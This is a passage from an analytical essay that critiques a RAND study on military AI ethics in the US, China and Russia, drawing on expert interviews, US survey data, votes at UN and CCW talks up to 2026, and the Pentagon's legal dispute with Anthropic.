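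The passage on fake videos has the same problem. The researchers thought that Russia and the United States probably differed ethically over doctored footage of foreign leaders. More than three-quarters of their American respondents opposed its use by the US military, while experts expected the Russian government to have no qualms about it. The researchers admitted that they had not polled Russians, but they still compared the American public with the Russian government. Those two might disagree even if the publics of both countries held the same views, and so did their governments.

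Some differences remain whichever measure is used. The United States had published a policy with named procedures, and its weapons reviews were more open. Google's employees could protest against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone imagery, and get their company to leave it. These differences make it easier to hold the American government to its word, but they are weaker evidence of how much American leaders cared about ethics.

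The RAND study should have drawn its contrast more tentatively, because the evidence was thin. It used what was available, but much of Russia's military research budget is secret, and neither China nor Russia had published anything like the American Directive 3000.09. Their silence is still somewhat informative, since a government that is proud of its safeguards has a reason to describe them. On one point the evidence was directly comparable, because all three governments had stated their positions in Geneva, where the United States and Russia were on the same side.

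### The missing weakness

The Air Force had asked about exploitable ethical or cultural limits. Morgan and colleagues answered that their analysis "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses among these states at this time", but they did not define an exploitable weakness. Their interviewers asked experts what risks would arise if the United States decided not to use the technology in a given scenario, which comes close to the Air Force's question, but the team did not code or statistically analyse the answers. Because the researchers looked fairly briefly, their finding is not strong evidence that no such weaknesses existed.

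The finding is also hard to reconcile with the summary's contrast. If scruples had kept the United States from acquiring useful weapons while China and Russia had no such scruples, that would be exactly the weakness the Air Force feared. Perhaps restraint put the United States at little disadvantage because the weapons were not yet very good, or perhaps China and Russia were also holding back, for reasons of control and reliability. The country chapters contain evidence for both explanations, and either one should have eased the fear behind the study.

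### Votes and declarations since 2018

Morgan and colleagues predicted that states were unlikely to agree on a ban or other regulation "in the near term", because the major military powers saw too much value in the technology. They thought a non-binding declaration would be easier to reach. Both forecasts have held up. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which lists good practices such as legal reviews and careful testing. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of international summits on the subject, and each summit produced a non-binding text.

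| Step | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Issued it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Summit blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
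| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The early rows fit the study's ranking fairly well, with the United States the most willing to make commitments and Russia the least. By the end of 2025, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, the United States was voting with Russia. At least some of the restraint RAND attributed to the United States therefore seems to have depended on the administration. Most other governments kept voting the other way, and 163 states supported a new resolution in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

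In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short and nobody can verify it, but it supports the study's view that Beijing takes strategic risks seriously, because China had no obvious need to make it.

The Pentagon's policy is now uncertain. The Biden administration reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate human judgement. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). Tan (2026) found in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

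The Pentagon's organisation is changing faster than its rules. On 30 September, the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because the Pentagon was buying new technology too slowly (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command does not by itself reduce human control over weapons, but RAND's description of American leaders as reluctant to field autonomous systems is no longer accurate.

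### The Geneva talks in 2026

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group finished a report on autonomous weapons. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Washington Post found from documents and three people familiar with the talks that American and Russian diplomats had cut several safeguards from the report on the last day. In InternetUA's retelling, the cuts took about 15 hours behind closed doors, and each delegation brought around ten lawyers. The delegations removed a requirement that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", a reference to ethical considerations, and a rule that a human should review targets chosen by AI before an attack.

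These cuts fit poorly with two of the study's findings. Morgan and colleagues had seen a "developing consensus" that people must stay involved in the use of force, and human review of targets is about the simplest form of involvement. They had also hoped that a shared interest in reliable weapons would help rivals cooperate. Washington and Moscow surely still want weapons that work, but they rejected an international standard of reliability that other countries could hold them to.

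The review conference in November went the same way. According to Løvold, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. Supporters spent the week offering weaker wording. At about two in the morning on the final night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The final text leaves open whether the result will be binding.

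Løvold, who blamed both countries, openly favours a treaty. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, blamed Russia for the weakening, while The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* listed Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Russia's part is clear from all these accounts, but the American share is harder to measure because a government that dislikes a text can stay fairly quiet while another blocks it.

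The treaty forecast was right, for the reason Morgan and colleagues gave. It was a fairly safe prediction, since any member of the CCW can block a treaty there. They also assumed that a treaty would need the consent of the major military powers, which is true only inside the CCW. Other governments concluded the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions outside it, without the United States, China or Russia. Løvold expects that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to try the same.

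## What experts and the American public thought, and what the study advised

Without a treaty, the limits on American autonomous weapons depend on what officials choose and on what voters and engineers will accept. Morgan and colleagues studied those attitudes through interviews and an online survey, and based part of their advice to the Air Force on the results.

### Speed as benefit and risk

The team chose its experts using publications, its own knowledge and suggestions from the Air Force. It invited about 30 people, and 24 accepted in time for a structured interview. All but one were men. Nine had worked in government and seven had served in the armed forces.

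When the interviewers asked what benefits of AI came to mind, the experts named faster decisions most often, 13 times. Many had Boyd's OODA loop in mind. They also mentioned better target recognition, the ability to sift more data than analysts can read, and machines that could enter areas too dangerous for crews. The risk they named most often, seven times, was that AI might make decisions too fast.

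Morgan and colleagues also urged caution about speed. Faster decisions save little time if most of the delay comes from moving troops or waiting for a missile to arrive. In a standoff, it may be better to give the other side time to back down. The fastest system may also be less reliable.

When the interviewers asked about ethics, 11 answers mentioned AI making a decision that a person should make, and nine mentioned trusting the machine too much. These figures are not comparable with the seven mentions of excessive speed, because they came from a more pointed question. Three experts were less worried about defensive systems, but four said there was no clear line between defence and offence. This disagreement matters because the study later relies on the distinction to interpret public opinion.

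The team also analyzed statistically which answers occurred together. The benefits formed a single cluster, while the risks divided loosely into dangerous errors, a greater chance of war, and overconfidence. With 24 interviewees, a few different answers could easily change these groupings, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of specialists' worries than of how common each one was.

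### What the public accepted

Survey respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 3 as neutral. Most statements said that it was "ethically permissible" for the US military to do something. The averages below are for the 1,586 usable responses.

| Action by the US military | Average |
|---|---|
| Use a computer program to locate enemy targets | 4.26 |
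| Use a drone swarm to protect soldiers from attacking enemy drones | 4.13 |
| Let a fighter jet take over from a distracted pilot and fly home | 4.06 |
| Use a drone swarm to destroy enemy drones before they attack | 3.89 |
| Use missiles that find and destroy targets only with human authorisation | 3.82 |
| Use autonomous weapons when an enemy is winning with them | 3.82 |
| Continue to invest in military AI | 3.69 |
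| Use a drone swarm to attack enemy combatants | 3.15 |
| Use autonomous weapons when an enemy is winning without them | 3.05 |
| Let the jet take over and destroy the remaining targets | 2.75 |
| Use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation | 2.20 |
| Use such missiles close to civilians | 2.13 |
| Make fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations | 1.91 |

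Sixty-three percent of the Americans surveyed supported continued investment in military AI, and 16 percent opposed it. Sixty-three percent also expected autonomous weapons to be more accurate and precise than humans. Yet 53 percent wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons, while 22 percent disagreed. Fifty-seven percent thought such weapons were ethically prohibited because nobody could hold them accountable, and 46 percent because they violated human dignity. These views are compatible, since a person can support AI for logistics or intelligence and still want to ban weapons that kill by themselves.

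Almost 70 percent of respondents objected to missiles that attacked without authorisation, while 17 percent approved. When the statement required authorisation, those proportions roughly reversed. Respondents were also much more willing to let drones attack other drones than to let them attack people. For a swarm attacking people, 45 percent would allow it and 33 percent would not. Fake videos were the least acceptable item in the survey, even though they are not lethal.

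Morgan and colleagues concluded that the public had few qualms about AI that analyses intelligence or advises commanders, and that few citizens would worry about Project Maven. They based this on the 87 percent who approved of using software to locate enemy targets. But the survey statement described "a computer program" that analyses data, and did not mention AI, drones or the strike that might follow. Most people would probably accept such a program in an intelligence office, but the result is much weaker evidence that they would accept an algorithm that nominates people for attack.

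The sample also makes the exact percentages doubtful. Men made up 56 percent of respondents, compared with 49 percent of the population, and Democrats made up 44 percent, compared with 31 percent. Hispanic Americans made up 6 percent, a third of their share of the population. Men were more accepting of autonomy than women, and Democrats less accepting than Republicans, so the excess of men and the excess of Democrats partly offset each other. The study reports a margin of error of two percentage points for some answers, but that covers only chance variation, not bias from how people joined the sample.

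The chapter wrongly says that respondents with military experience felt more strongly that the United States should seek a ban. The appendix gives their average as 3.55, almost the same as the 3.53 for people who had neither served nor worked in government. The veterans were more accepting of missiles that attack without authorisation, averaging 2.69 against 2.13.

### When American forces are losing

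The two statements that matter most for the study's advice both describe a battle that an enemy is winning. If the enemy was not using autonomous weapons, 40 percent of respondents thought it was permissible for the United States to use them and 36 percent disagreed. If the enemy was using them, 67 percent thought it was permissible and 13 percent disagreed.

The two statements differ only in what the enemy does, so the 27-point rise suggests that the enemy's conduct mattered to these respondents. Morgan and colleagues took this as a sign of how wars escalate, with one side feeling justified in crossing a threshold once the other has. They supposed that people in other countries would react similarly.

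The researchers also concluded that Americans become more willing to use autonomous weapons when they are losing, but the evidence for that is weak. No statement described the same weapons in an even battle, so the researchers compared the 40 percent who accepted them when losing with the 17 percent who accepted missiles that attack without human authorisation. But the statement about losing did not rule out human involvement. A closer comparison is the drone swarm attacking enemy combatants, which 45 percent accepted although nobody was losing. On that comparison, the prospect of defeat did not increase acceptance.

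The study goes further in its closing pages, stating that the public "understands the need to match enemy escalation to avoid defeat". Respondents had said that using the weapons would be permissible, but they were not asked whether it was necessary, whether it would prevent defeat, or whether they would accept the risk of a wider war.

### Other surveys

Brookings, a research institution in Washington, polled 2,000 American internet users in August 2018, as the RAND team was finishing its work. It asked whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare. Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no, and the rest were unsure. When Brookings added that adversaries were already developing them, support rose to 45 percent and opposition fell to 25 percent.

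RAND also found an increase, and a 2016 survey by the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that fear of foreign development raised support. But the overall levels were very different, with 63 percent in favour of investing in RAND's survey and 30 percent in favour of developing in Brookings's. Brookings allowed people to say they didn't know, and its phrase "developed for warfare" sounds harsher than RAND's continuing to "invest in artificial intelligence technology for military use". The samples differed too, but such a large gap between two polls from the same year is a reason not to quote either figure as the level of American support.

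RAND lacked data on foreign opinion, which *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) now provides. In January 2026, the researchers asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They had registered their hypotheses in advance. The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

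The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. It averaged 4.31 in the United States, 4.98 in China, 5.06 in Taiwan and 3.89 in Britain, the only country below the neutral point of 4. Chinese respondents were more permissive than Americans, which gives some support to the fear of a rival with fewer scruples. But Taiwanese respondents were more permissive still, so the difference probably isn't due to Communist rule alone. People in different countries may also use the scale differently, and Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise military technology.

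Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support, and the rest was among people in the same country. The Air Force had originally asked about national "ethical or cultural limits", and this result suggests that public opinion, at least, differs little by country. People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, as were people who were more willing to use military force in general.

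Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who saw AI as dangerous to oppose its military use, but found them slightly more supportive. One explanation they offer is a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other, which gives the other more to fear. People may want their own army to have a dangerous technology if they assume that rivals will get it. Another explanation is that some people see AI as important, in both good and bad ways. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

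A more recent American poll looks far less permissive. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults, conducted on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute, and weighted to match the population. Seventy-nine percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent preferred to research them without deploying them.

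Differences in wording could explain much of Americans' apparent turn against autonomous weapons since 2018. Morning Consult asked about a general principle, while RAND's two statements about losing described a particular emergency. The nine-country survey asked both kinds of question. Its American respondents averaged 6.05 out of 7 in agreeing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they rated the fully autonomous defence system slightly above neutral. People seem to support the principle strongly without applying it strictly to particular cases. Neither 2026 survey repeated RAND's comparison of an enemy with and without autonomous weapons, so they cannot show whether the 27-point rise would still appear.

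### The six recommendations

The study's last chapter promises five recommendations but gives six. It addresses the first three to the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the others to military leaders working with the State Department:

1. Organise, train and equip forces for a world in which AI is prominent in every kind of warfare.
2. Understand how to address the ethical concerns of technologists, companies and the public.
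3. Explain to the public how the military is reducing ethical risks, so as to avoid a backlash against "killer robots".
4. Follow the CCW talks and the positions that governments take there.
5. Cooperate with allies on technology and align policies with them.
6. Explore ways to build confidence and reduce risk with China, Russia and others.

The survey bears mainly on the second and third recommendations. Morgan and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to repeat such surveys regularly and to talk directly with its critics, which is good advice even if one doubts their numbers. They also wanted officials to stress that the military was concentrating on work the public liked, such as protecting troops, complying with the laws of war and improving logistics.

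That message would be accurate only while the Air Force was not preparing fully autonomous weapons, but the study's closing advice requires some preparation. Under that advice, a human would normally authorise each attack, though some systems would need to be capable of full autonomy. If an enemy began using fully autonomous weapons, "U.S. forces should be able to match this escalation" while obeying the law of armed conflict.

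### Does matching feed the race?

A force can't match an enemy's autonomous weapons during a battle unless it has already built and tested its own. Beijing and Moscow would see or suspect that preparation, and could use the same argument to justify theirs. All three countries might then develop weapons that each would prefer nobody had. Morgan and colleagues warned of a similar "race to the bottom" in which states field AI before they have made it safe.

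They replied that refusing to compete while rivals develop dangerous capabilities would "cede the field", which they called unacceptable. They expected precautions to reduce the danger: careful testing, operator training, rules of engagement, and controls that let commanders intervene. They also hoped that talks with China and Russia would help.

This is a fair reply to proposals that the United States give up military AI altogether, but it doesn't settle the narrower question of whether to prepare weapons for use without human control. Deterrence would be a stronger argument for preparing them, since an enemy that expects a response in kind gains less by removing human control first. But deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has done so, which is hard when the push of a button can change a weapon's mode. A commander who wrongly believes that the enemy has removed human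 control might become the first to remove it.

One scenario the team wrote for its interviews shows where this could lead. Enemy air defences are destroying American aircraft over disputed islands. American leaders let missiles attack radars autonomously, and the air battle turns in their favour. Their AI system then predicts that the enemy, also advised by AI, will strike American bases and aircraft carriers, and it recommends attacking the enemy's homeland first. The scenario is not evidence about real wars, but it describes the danger of matching better than the recommendations do.

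The promised controls also fit poorly with full autonomy. The study calls for commanders to be able to intervene promptly "in all cases", which amounts to keeping a human on the loop. The controls won't help if the fighting is too fast for a person to intervene. If a person can keep up, speed is no reason to make the weapon fully autonomous, though enemy jamming of communications might be.

### From Google to Anthropic

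The advice on trust arose from Google's dispute over Project Maven. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees reportedly signed a letter asking the company never to build "warfare technology". Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It continued to work with the military, and had offered its cloud services to American special forces. Other companies, such as Palantir, continued to develop military AI without apparent unease.

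Morgan and colleagues saw a "deficit of trust" and urged the Pentagon to convince technologists that it took their concerns seriously. Their survey could not help much with this, because the engineers whose cooperation the Pentagon needed evidently did not think like the average respondent. Google's staff objected to Project Maven even though it analysed images, which is close to the use that the public accepted most readily.

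The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been more serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

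The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation under a different law, which it found was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

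Both sides have reasonable concerns. A military can't easily depend on a supplier that might restrict its product during a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a company that believes its system is too unreliable to kill without supervision has good reason not to supply it for that use.

Public outreach would not have resolved this, because Anthropic wanted a binding limit rather than a promise to take its concerns seriously. Its condition on weapons was close to the study's normal rule of human authorisation, but would have blocked the study's exception for matching an enemy. The study recommends both regaining technologists' trust and keeping full autonomy available, but does not discuss the possibility that keeping this option might prevent the Pentagon from regaining that trust.

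The public leaned towards Anthropic in a Morning Consult poll taken before the courts had ruled. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53 percent would let AI companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29 percent would require companies to give the military full access. Of those who had heard of the dispute, 50 percent called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35 percent thought it necessary for national security. But 56 percent of all respondents had heard little or nothing about it, so these opinions could change. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22 percent of respondents chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 percent chose the military and 14 percent chose AI companies.
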